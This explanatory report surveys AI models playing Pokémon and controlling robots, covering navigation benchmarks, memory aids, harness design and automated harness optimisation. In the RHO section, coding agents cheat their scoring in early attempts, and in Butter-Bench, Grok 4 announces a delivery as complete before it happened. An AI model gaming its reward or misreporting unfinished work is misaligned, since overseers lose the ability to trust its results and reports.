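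A vision-only harness probably still included some memory, because a whole playthrough doesn't fit in a context window. Stronger models may gain more from memory. When Anthropic let models keep notes in files while playing the card game Slay the Spire, the files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

Current models still play slowly. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counted the game frames that models needed to reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and Grok 4.6 477,140, while the human record is about 40,435. At the Game Boy's 60 frames a second, Opus 5 played for about 45 minutes, compared with about 11 for the record. Kimi K3 never reached the badge. A test that recorded only whether a model reached it would have given the other three the same score.

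### Had the model memorised the game?

In July 2026 the blogger qingze tested Anthropic's claim about Fable 5 with a harness of about 800 lines of code (*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*). qingze had first examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses. Only one of them gave the model just screenshots. Another read the game's memory, converted the screen to text, and never showed the model a picture.

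Each turn, qingze's harness gave Fable 5 one screenshot and the text of its own notes. The model had one tool for pressing buttons and another for rewriting the notes. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the conversation with a summary the model had written. The instructions told the model to treat its notes as guesses, because a small model in an earlier test had written that all movement failed and then followed that note rather than the screen for more than 1,800 turns.

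Fable 5 delivered the first errand by turn 278 and won the first badge by turn 1,785, at a cost of $65.40. qingze stopped the run after 2,000 turns. The run supports Anthropic's claim for the opening of the game, but it was a single attempt on a Chinese fan translation.

It is much weaker evidence of what finishing the game would cost. At that rate, eight badges would take about 14,000 turns and cost about $520. But qingze also reports that the 2,000 turns used only 19 minutes of game time, out of roughly 25 hours for a human playthrough, and at that rate the whole game would take about 158,000 turns and cost about $5,800. The session lasted nearly seven hours, and qingze writes that the game never paused while the model was thinking, so the game clock should show hours rather than 19 minutes. If the game did pause, the agent avoided the delays that make screen agents miss moving targets.

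When qingze read the model's reasoning, it suggested that Fable 5 was drawing on remembered knowledge of the game, which made the run look less like a test of vision. At turn 78, the model wrote in its notes that its rival would choose the creature Charmander, and that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" in the next city and bring it back. It did not receive the parcel until turn 219. Later it recognised a minor opponent from his opening line and tried to recall his team. Its instructions had included a warning in capital letters not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon. Such an instruction can't remove what a model learned in training, and FireRed walkthroughs are widely available online.

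As a control, qingze ran the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal, which is set in a different region. Fable 5 spent 763 turns without getting past the first road, although it knew which city to head for and correctly worked out that the road's ledges could be crossed in only one direction. In qingze's view, the model plays well where it remembers the game in detail.

The control is too weak to establish that. The session restarted the game from the beginning three times but kept the model's notes, so the notes may have described progress that no longer existed. The agent also got stuck on the same road each time, so that road's awkward layout alone could explain the result. The reasoning log shows that Fable 5 remembered events, names and errands in FireRed, but not that it remembered where the walls were.

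The objection doesn't refute Anthropic's narrower claim. Fable 5 did play without maps or game text, and it had to read the screen and choose the right buttons whatever it remembered. Memory also can't easily explain why later models did better. Earlier Claude models knew the game's story too, and that knowledge didn't get them through Mt. Moon quickly or help them see the switches in Victory Road. Training on the game specifically could explain some of the improvement, but qingze found no evidence for or against it.

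The objection does undermine the inference from Pokémon to unfamiliar work, especially for keeping track of a task. A model that knows the game's plot can work out where to go next even if its notes record only that it has one badge. A company's own expense procedure is not in the training data, so an agent that loses its notes there can't recover the remaining steps from what it learned in training. The puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 are a better guide to such work because their rules are new to the model, and GPT-6 Astra's score on them depended heavily on the harness.

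A fairer Pokémon test would use a version of the game with altered geography, where remembered directions would be wrong. qingze planned to try this next. If Fable 5 crossed the altered map at about the same pace as the original, its memory of the original map would explain little of its success.

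## Robots that lose their place: household and navigation tests

Several Pokémon harnesses read the character's location from the game's memory, but a robot's harness has to estimate the robot's position from its movements, camera frames and distance sensors, and the estimate can be wrong. *SpatialWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents in simulated environments, lists "spatial disorientation" as one kind of failure, in which the agent loses track of its position and can't get back to a place it needs.

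Errors of direction do the most damage. If a robot's i-th move covers a distance dᵢ while it faces direction θᵢ, its position relative to the start is

x = Σ dᵢ cos θᵢ, y = Σ dᵢ sin θᵢ

An error in one turn carries over into every later heading. Suppose a model sends a robot around a square with 5-metre sides, and each 90-degree turn covers only 85 degrees. The robot ends its lap 1.3 metres from where it started and, after the fourth turn, faces 20 degrees away from its original direction. A position calculated only from the commands would put it back at the start. Click errors don't accumulate this way, because the harness measures each click from the corner of the screen, not from the previous click.

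Many robots limit the drift with simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), software that draws a floor map and keeps matching new sensor readings against it. But a floor map doesn't show whether somebody has left their desk. Commands can also fail without an error message, as when a robot pushes against a door frame and doesn't move.

### Butter-Bench

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of how well language models cope with this. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in real workplaces, put six models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. Each model could drive the robot a set distance, rotate it, take a photo, view the map, send the robot to a point on the map, wait, return to the charging dock and exchange messages with people. The harness supplied photos and a marked map before and after every movement.

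Each model ran each of the six tasks five times. Three people did the same tasks with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Tell which package holds butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
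| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Carry out a whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

The other three models averaged 27% or less. Gemini led Opus 4.1 by only one run out of 30, so the ranking means little, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be chance.

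In one run of the butter task, Opus 4.1 lost its place while trying to get a better view of a paper bag, the correct package of the three in its first photo. It turned 45 degrees right, concluded it had overshot, and turned 90 degrees left twice, so it ended up facing 135 degrees to the left of its starting direction. Turning 45 degrees left after the first turn would have restored the original view. It wrote, "I'm lost! Time to go back to base and get my bearings," and never answered the question. The harness had reported the angle of every turn, so the model could have worked out its direction by adding them up. In a successful run, GPT-5 drove 20 centimetres forward, read the sticker on the bag and answered.

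Grok 4 lost track of a delivery even though it had not lost its position. It sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and ordered the robot back to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. The model treated its own announcement as evidence that the delivery was complete. Each of the six models failed all five attempts at the task in which the recipient was absent. The map marked where the person usually sat, and the models didn't act on what the camera showed there.

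The 4-metre task shows how a score can overstate a model's ability. To reach the kitchen, the model had to divide the route into legs. Opus 4.1 had the best result, 60%, which Sharrock and colleagues attribute to luck. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, regardless of walls, and the failed attempts happened to nudge the robot around the corner until the kitchen was within range. Without its three successes on this task, Opus 4.1's average would be 27% instead of 37%.

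### Eleven tasks for a robot dog

The published Butter-Bench scores stop with models from 2025. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested later models at Anthropic on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. A ready-made controller moved the legs, while the language model set the speed and turning rate and received frames from a forward camera. Six of the eleven navigation tasks bear directly on keeping one's place:

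| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Return home | Follow coloured markers along a winding path, then get back to the start after the markers vanish |
| Drift detection | Patrol four points while the harness secretly distorts its commands |
| Turn correction | See from the image after a turn that the turn fell short, and finish it |
| Invisible walls | Reach a visible goal although unseen walls block the direct way |
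| Explore and report | Roam an arena, then answer questions about its layout from memory |
| One-shot course | Plan every command in advance from a map, with no camera |

On a combined scale from 0 to 100, Claude Mythos Preview scored between 40.2 and 54.1, depending on how much it reasoned. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 whether it used no reasoning, a fixed reasoning budget or its maximum setting. Scores rose sharply from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, then stayed roughly level through Opus 4.7.

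Scores on individual tasks still moved in both directions during that plateau. Opus 4.7 gained 24 points over Opus 4.6 on turn correction and 11 on returning home, but fell from 15% to 3% on invisible walls. Each model had 100 trials per setting, or about nine per task if the researchers spread them evenly, so a single run could account for a 12-point change.

Berman and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is keeping track of where the robot is. The models are also weak at planning without feedback. On an easy L-shaped course, Mythos Preview did well after one practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 ever finished, even with twenty practice runs. The models had learned a sequence of commands for one hallway, which didn't help them plan a harder route.

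### A compass helps more than a better picture

The researchers then tried giving the models extra help with perception:

| Aid | What the model receives | Effect on the navigation score |
|---|---|---|
| Compass | The robot's direction in degrees, as text | Higher in every configuration tested |
| Third-person camera | A view from behind and above, in place of the forward view | Opus 4.6 down 3.6 points, Opus 4.7 up 5.8, Mythos Preview up 10.7 |
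| Crosshair | A green mark at the centre of the image | Close to none |
| Depth map | Colours over the image that show distance | Close to none, slightly harmful for stronger models |

In both the navigation and robot arm tests, a short, exact measurement helped more than a richer image. The compass reports the robot's heading, which is what drifts. On the square route, the model would read 85 degrees after the first turn and add the missing five. The third-person camera helped mostly where the robot had to track its own position over time, and it hurt most models on turn correction, which depends on the forward view. On a robot arm, a cursor that reported the distance to whatever it pointed at raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%, while depth maps did little.

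*360CityArena* (2026), a test of navigation in realistic city scenes, found that telling agents their current location brought inconsistent gains across tasks. Agents also overshot, answered too early and went round in loops, which knowing their location can't prevent by itself.

An aid such as a crosshair can also mislead a model, because it marks a single line of sight and the robot needs a clear strip of floor as wide as its body. On a physical Go2, Opus 4.6 used the crosshair sensibly in a hallway. It saw the hallway drifting to the left of the mark, concluded that it was facing too far right, and corrected. In another run, it saw a small trash can to the left of the crosshair and decided the way was clear. The can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

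No model managed to walk the robot once around the office hallways with any harness the researchers tried. Some walked past the opening where they should have turned. Others mistakenly placed themselves well into the next corridor before they had entered it, and turned again. On a route like this, a model that is wrong about which corridor it is in is also wrong about which instruction comes next.

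### What GPT-6 Astra changed

Two months later, *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's newest model on 100 routes through simulated buildings. An instruction might direct it from a kitchen through a small living area to the bedroom on the left. GPT-6 Astra had one forward camera and no map, and it moved in steps of 25 centimetres and turns of 15 degrees. A run succeeded if the model chose to stop within 3 metres of the goal. It succeeded in 81.3% of runs at the highest reasoning setting and 75.7% at the medium one. The best earlier result from a general model was 66.0%. That model used panoramic images and a reconstruction of the scene, and may have been tested on different routes.

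Astra was unreliable across repeated runs. Each route was run six times, three per setting. Of the 100 routes, Astra completed 62 on every run, 30 on only some runs, and eight on none.

The failures resemble those of agents on screens. In one run, Astra had to reach a living area with a fireplace and two white sofas. It saw a fireplace and pale seating, reported that it had arrived and stopped 14.5 metres from the goal. In another, it sent eight forward commands in a row, for a total of 2 metres, but the images before and after were pixel-identical. The movement tool reports how many commands it executed, not whether the robot moved, just as a click on a dead button can return "OK". That run used up its 500 moves and ended 35.4 metres from the goal.

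A harness could easily flag identical images, but the benefit would be small. Of the 56 failed runs at the highest setting, only four contained a detectable stall of this kind. In nearly 50, the model ended the run in the wrong place. Checking whether the robot has reached its destination would therefore address far more of the failures, for example by comparing the rooms it has passed through with those in the instruction.

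Longer routes remain much harder. In October, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reported success of around 90% on similar route-following tests, after Astra had written itself notes from training routes and received up to ten times the usual number of steps. With the same help, Astra scored lowest of twelve benchmarks on LHPR-VLN, whose tasks require reaching several destinations in sequence, and the extra steps improved its score only modestly. The report describes agents that got stuck on the way to an intermediate destination, lost track of the plan and wandered. With physical robots, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, but in only 9 of 23 attempts at navigation and search with a wheeled robot.

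Agents can judge their progress more easily when they can see the destination. *UrbanGround* (2026), a benchmark set in a real-scale city, found that some models could complete short routes to a visible goal. Success fell substantially on routes of about the same length when the models had to work out the destination themselves.

### Notes pinned to a map

A written record helped phone agents on long tasks, and a similar record helps robots if it also includes locations. *SuperNav-1.5* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses SLAM software to draw a floor map and divide it into areas. The agent adds notes at places it considers worth remembering. Each note has a name, a description, some facts and the robot's position. A small separate model describes areas the robot has passed but not explored. To go somewhere, the agent picks a marker on the map, and ordinary route-planning software takes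 the robot there.

They compared this with an earlier version, SuperNav, in which the agent relies on the history of its own interactions. GPT-5.6 Terra ran both. On searches for a single object the two were almost level, at 79.3% and 78.0%. Where the robot had to find several objects in order, the new version completed 52% of the tasks and the old one 34%. The advantage appears only after the second object:

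| Object in the sequence | Tasks that reach this length | History only | Map with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 85.3% | 82.7% |
| Second | 150 | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Third | 112 | 48.2% | 59.8% |
| Fourth | 75 | 38.7% | 56.0% |
| Fifth | 38 | 39.5% | 60.5% |

The difference in the last row is only 23 successes against 15, but the pattern is consistent with the benefit coming from remembering places seen earlier. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notes, because the new version also plans whole routes across the map.

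A robot can't use a saved map on a later visit until it knows its position on the map, and two similar rooms can fit the same sensor readings. The agent therefore compares what it sees with its notes to guess which area the robot is in, and the software matches the robot's surroundings against only that part of the map. The guess could be wrong, so the system accepts a match only if it passes further checks. On a second visit from a new starting point, memory raised the success rate from 78% to 82% and shortened the routes.

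The map can also be wrong. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, a collaboration with Andon Labs, models wrote the software for an indoor drone, including code to build a 3D model of an office from video. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the reference solution on four of five parts, but not on this reconstruction. On the real drone, errors in the reconstruction carried over into position estimates and route planning, and the drone flew at a wall that Fable 5 had misidentified as a doorway.

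### What a screen agent doesn't face

False arrivals, ignored stalls and forgotten plans all have close counterparts on a screen, but a robot's own movement can also make its notes false. *How Far Are Large Multimodal Models from Human-Level Spatial Action?* (2026) describes an agent flying through a simulated city with a building below it. It flew on until the building was behind it, looked down, concluded "No building below" and abandoned its goal. "The building is below me" was true when the agent observed it but became false within a few moves. A note in map coordinates, like those in SuperNav-1.5, stays true however the robot moves. Likewise, the approved claim in a spreadsheet stays in row 214 wherever the agent scrolls.

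Looking again is also harder for a robot. A screen agent can reopen the reimbursement guide in a few turns, but a robot has to travel back to the room, and each metre adds to the uncertainty about its position.

Robots can also accidentally undo finished work. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a simulated robot that had stored a laptop and hung headphones on a stand. It went back to adjust one earcup and pulled the headphones off, and they were still off when it ran out of steps. A checklist would still have listed the headphones as done. A saved spreadsheet row can also change, but an agent rarely changes one by accident.

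Finally, a home keeps changing while the model thinks. In a simulated apartment whose clock never paused, Astra opened a refrigerator to put away milk, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. It also watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but it turned the burner off about 90 seconds too late and the egg charred. A test that checked only the final state would have missed the open refrigerator, because the door was closed by the end.

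## Robot harnesses: from single moves to tools the model writes itself

Once a robot has located itself, it still has to move its joints and close its gripper on the right object. The harness determines how much of this the language model does itself. It can send the model's commands straight to the motors, run a program the model has written, or let the model steer a policy (here, a neural network trained to move the robot). Berman and colleagues, whose robot-dog tests showed how easily models lose their place, also compared these interfaces and found that a model's score depended as much on the interface and the robot's body as on the model.

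### From motor commands to trained policies

| Interface | What the model does | When it has to reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses every force, joint or gripper command | Before every movement |
| Code | Writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into commands | Before the run |
| Reinforcement learning | Designs the reward and the training for a new policy | Before the run |
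| Trained policy | Steers an existing policy with speeds, instructions or corrections | During the run |

On legged robots, direct control fails partly because models reply too slowly. Keeping such a robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, but a model that doesn't reason first produces one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulator between replies to test what a faster model could do. Even with the pauses, no model got the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, to stand up from the floor. Code avoids the delay because it runs at the simulator's speed. With Python controllers, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview kept the four-legged Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds.

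A robot arm bolted to a table can't fall over, so it can wait for the next command. Berman and colleagues tested one on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Under direct control, the model sent seven numbers at a time to move, turn, and open or close the gripper. After each movement it received new images and force readings, but never the objects' positions.

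The best model, Mythos Preview, completed 11 of 200 runs (5.5%), and several models completed none. Newer models still got further before failing. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped the right object more often than Mythos Preview, but it made more mistakes and finished fewer tasks.

Forgetting was not the main problem on these arm tasks. When the researchers cut the models' history to the first ten turns plus the last six or twelve, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some models improved. Unlike a phone's home screen, a picture of the kitchen shows most of the task state, including whether the plate is on the stove. However, models that lost the first turn forgot basic conventions and got stuck in loops.

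### Supervising a policy that already works

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. One VLA, MolmoAct, completes 86% of LIBERO tasks on its own, according to the newsletter Understanding Robots. Berman and colleagues had MolmoAct propose each movement and a language model accept, change or replace it.

Every language model did far better supervising MolmoAct than controlling the robot directly, but worse than MolmoAct alone. The best supervisors lost only part of MolmoAct's performance, while early ones lost most of it. Mythos Preview, the strongest model under direct control, did worse as a supervisor than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often.

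The researchers then wrote three new tasks on which MolmoAct failed every time. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did better than MolmoAct alone, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant share. Older Claude models accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as on the familiar tasks, apparently without detecting that it was failing.

The evidence for a benefit is thin. Each model had only 36 runs on the new tasks, and the baseline was zero, so any success counts as a gain. The results still suggest a sensible design, in which the harness lets the VLA work alone on tasks it was trained for and lets the language model intervene on the rest. The harness would need a reliable way to tell the two kinds of task apart.

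### Robocurve's two harnesses

The company Robocurve tests general AI models on physical robots. According to its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, it built its open-source harness, Inspect Robots, because models that look strong in simulation can do much worse on real machines. In November 2026 it ran GPT-6.2 Astra on real robot arms for 120 trials in each of two harnesses. Astra scored 66% in Inspect Robots and 97% in OpenAI's Codex.

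In Inspect Robots, Astra moved the arms with a single tool called move_to. In Codex it could write programs, and it wrote two tools for itself, go and grip. The tools let it set the speed of a movement and send several movements in one turn.

The number of movements per turn largely determines how long a task takes. Suppose a task needs N movements of m seconds each, the model takes L seconds to reply, and each reply contains k movements. The total time is

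T = (N/k) × L + N × m

If a task needs 60 movements of two seconds each and every reply takes ten seconds, the task takes 12 minutes with one movement per reply and 4 minutes with five. These numbers are invented, but ten seconds per reply is realistic. In Berman and colleagues' tests, a turn with one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds without reasoning, and 15 to 60 seconds at a high reasoning setting. Faster movements shorten only the two minutes spent moving, so they help little until the model sends several movements per reply.

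Codex differs from Inspect Robots in much besides these tools, including how it manages the context window. Robocurve therefore ran a control experiment. It put the tools from Codex into its own harness and compared the old and new controls with the same model and the same allowance of model calls. The task was to stand three bottles upright. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports these results:

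| | Original controls | Controls with Astra's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average model cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Counting failed attempts, each success cost about $329 with the original controls and $12.72 with the new ones. Cost per attempt fell about 13-fold and time about fourfold, as one would expect if the main change was fewer calls. If the harness resent all earlier images with every call, as screen harnesses often do, making 3.6 times fewer calls would mean sending about 13 times fewer images.

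The control experiment is good evidence that the tools matter, because the model, the arms and the task stayed the same. Ten attempts per version is a small sample, but if the tools made no difference, there would be less than a 2% chance of all five failures occurring with the original version.

It doesn't explain the whole gap between 66% and 97%. The bottles are one task, and the tools may help less where the arm has to react to what it touches. Codex may also have helped in other ways, for example by letting Astra write a new script in the middle of a task. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of faster movements from the effect of sending several at once. A fixed allowance of calls favours the new tools too, since an agent that uses one call per movement can run out before it finishes.

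An engineer could have put a speed setting and a list of movements into Inspect Robots from the start. The advantage of letting the model write these tools is that nobody has to predict what each task will need.

As with batching on a screen, the model doesn't see what happens between the movements it sends together. If the gripper closes without catching anything, the arm still carries out the rest of the list. Bottles suit this approach because they usually stay where they are until the arm touches them. The model also now chooses the speed, and Laurente-Ticong advises companies that try such changes to keep the robot's safety limits unchanged.

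### Practice runs and saved instructions

On 25 November, the testing company Artificial Analysis published a test in which nine models each controlled a simulated G1 robot solely through code. The robot had three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, and a separate controller kept it balanced. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model got five practice runs to work out a strategy and save instructions for itself. It then attempted the task in new versions of the scene, with a different layout and lighting.

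These are some of the average scores, out of 100 with partial credit, that Laurente-Ticong lists:

| Model | Score | Newer version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 |

All the models worked under the same conditions, so the gains of 21 to 28 points come from the models and the instructions they wrote. Robocurve saw a larger jump earlier in the year. Its co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that success at placing a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with GPT-6 Astra. So a better model can help robots at least as much as a better harness.

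Grasping remained a problem after practice. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts, including every one at the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in the rack. Whenever a robot got a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

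In a separate experiment with a fragile dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although the instructions warned them. Saved instructions can specify where the robot should approach a dish from, but they don't supply the constant small corrections that keep it from slipping. Every model had the practice runs, so the test doesn't show how much the saved instructions helped.

*Robots' Last Exam*, a test from the same week, shows how much a robot's body adds to the difficulty. Nine models attempted 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. With free-floating grippers and a camera they could place anywhere, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five jobs, Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. With a simulated two-armed robot, the Astribot S1, no model finished any, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. A floating gripper can approach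 a cup from any side, but an arm has a limited reach and must keep its elbow out of the way.

Fable 5.2 also completed 46 of 80 single steps that began from a prepared scene. At that rate, three steps in a row would all succeed about 19% of the time, so many of the jobs would fail because of their length alone. The models rank in a different order in Artificial Analysis's results, where Astra led Fable by 13.5 points, which is a reason not to give either ranking much weight.

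### Doing the thinking in advance

*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) goes far beyond five practice runs. In its method, Robotics Harness Optimization, a coding agent spends up to 200 rounds writing and rewriting a robot's control software. The finished software runs without calling a language model.

One round works like this:

1. The harness picks an earlier version of the software and gives it to a coding agent, together with a record of how its recent runs went.
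2. The agent edits as many files as it likes. It can run its changes in the simulator, read the error messages and request a text description of how the scene changed.
3. The harness runs the old and new versions on the same small batch of practice runs, usually no more than two.
4. It keeps the new version only if that version earns a higher total reward.

Written out, with R for a version of the software, B for the batch and s for the reward between 0 and 1 on run τ, the rule is

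Σ_{τ∈B} s_τ(R_new) > Σ_{τ∈B} s_τ(R_old)

The harness then tests each surviving version on a larger set of runs. It keeps any version that is best on at least one run until other versions cover every run it was best on. A version that is good at lifting cubes but useless at two-armed work therefore remains available for later rounds. In the main experiment, most branches did not lead to better versions, and the version with the highest average score came from round 134.

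The agents cheated in early attempts, so the researchers walled off the simulator and the scoring program from them.

The main test was Robosuite, a set of seven simulated tasks for robot arms. The previous best system, CaP-Agent0, succeeded 68.3% of the time but called a language model up to 66 times per attempt. When limited to a single turn, it succeeded 24% of the time. The prepared software succeeded in 490 of 700 attempts, or 70.0%, without calling a language model. The 1.7-point lead could be due to chance, so the gain is in speed and cost while the robot works.

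The method's project page has a cleaner comparison, since both sides use the same model and tools. Elmaaroufi and colleagues report that a single coding agent that wrote its program in one session reached 30.0%, however long it was allowed to reason. Repeated testing and selection account for the method's other 40 points.

Preparation also helped when the scene changed. On standard LIBERO, the VLAs OpenVLA and π0.5 both succeed more than 90% of the time. On LIBERO-PRO, which swaps the starting positions of objects or alters the task descriptions, OpenVLA scored 0%, π0.5 12.8%, CaP-Agent0 18.2% and the prepared software 45.0%.

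The method can also improve a harness that keeps a language model in the loop. On O3DE, a set of simulated tasks, the researchers let the coding agent rewrite the robot agent's instructions and tools. Success on tasks held back for testing rose from 23.5% to 44.3%, with 27% fewer tool calls. This supports Robocurve's finding with a larger harness change and more tasks, though in simulation.

Preparation requires a simulator and a reward for each task, so it suits a robot that repeats known jobs better than one that takes new requests. It also didn't solve precise work such as fitting a nut onto a peg, where the software earned almost no reward even during practice. On the LIBERO-PRO tasks with swapped objects, the software scored 12.2%, worse than CaP-Agent0, perhaps because CaP-Agent0 can look at a failed attempt and revise its program.

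Simulated practice may not carry over to real arms either. In a project called ENPIRE, three coding agents solved the task of pushing a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two of them failed with the real block, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*. The researchers blame friction and other conditions that vary between attempts. Coding agents in the project also trained policies on up to eight real two-armed stations and reached success rates of up to 99% on tasks such as sorting pins into a box.

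### Speed, cost and the doubts of roboticists

Specialised models are much faster. Physical Intelligence's first VLA, π0, needs 73 milliseconds to produce a second of motion, so the arm never has to wait. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters, while estimates for GPT-6 Astra run to trillions. In a Robocurve test, Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to remove a piece of paper covering a bowl and put a block inside, and a specialised model took about seven seconds.

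Better tools narrow this gap but don't close it. Four minutes for three bottles is still slow, and at $12.72 per attempt the model costs about $190 per hour of robot work. In the Artificial Analysis test, too, the robot spent only a small part of each session moving.

GPT-6 Astra's abilities shocked people in the field when it came out in September, but the Yale doctoral student Haoxiang You told Understanding Robots that "currently it's not very useful". Zeyu Shen of Princeton objected that Astra is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board, so a robot would need a small local model in case its connection failed. Robocurve's November result partly addresses the speed problem but makes the reaction problem worse, because an arm working through a list of movements can't respond to a surprise until the list ends. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large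 model might eventually do both the reasoning and the movement.

Benchmarks can't settle this yet. GPT-6 Astra briefly led the simulated part of RoboDojo, a set of 42 tasks, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. It did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and badly on those that need precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. Understanding Robots points out that a few more precision tasks might have put another model first. Trials on real robots are also slow. The start-up Pantograph needed six robots and a day and a half to run 160, which helps to explain why Robocurve's control experiment had only ten attempts per version.

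In Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, describes AI-written code as a bridge between conventional engineering, which is dependable but doesn't adapt to new situations, and VLAs, which adapt but aren't yet dependable. His view fits the LIBERO-PRO results for prepared code, but the washing machine and the nut show that code doesn't yet handle delicate contact.

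Epoch AI expects general models to take on the parts of a robot's work that need less dexterity, such as understanding a request, deciding where objects belong and tracking progress through a plan. The robot maker Figure already uses OpenAI's models this way. Tracking progress will matter more as jobs get longer. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) notes that the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take people a few minutes at most, whereas rebuilding an engine takes hours and requires a robot to remember which parts it has already fitted.
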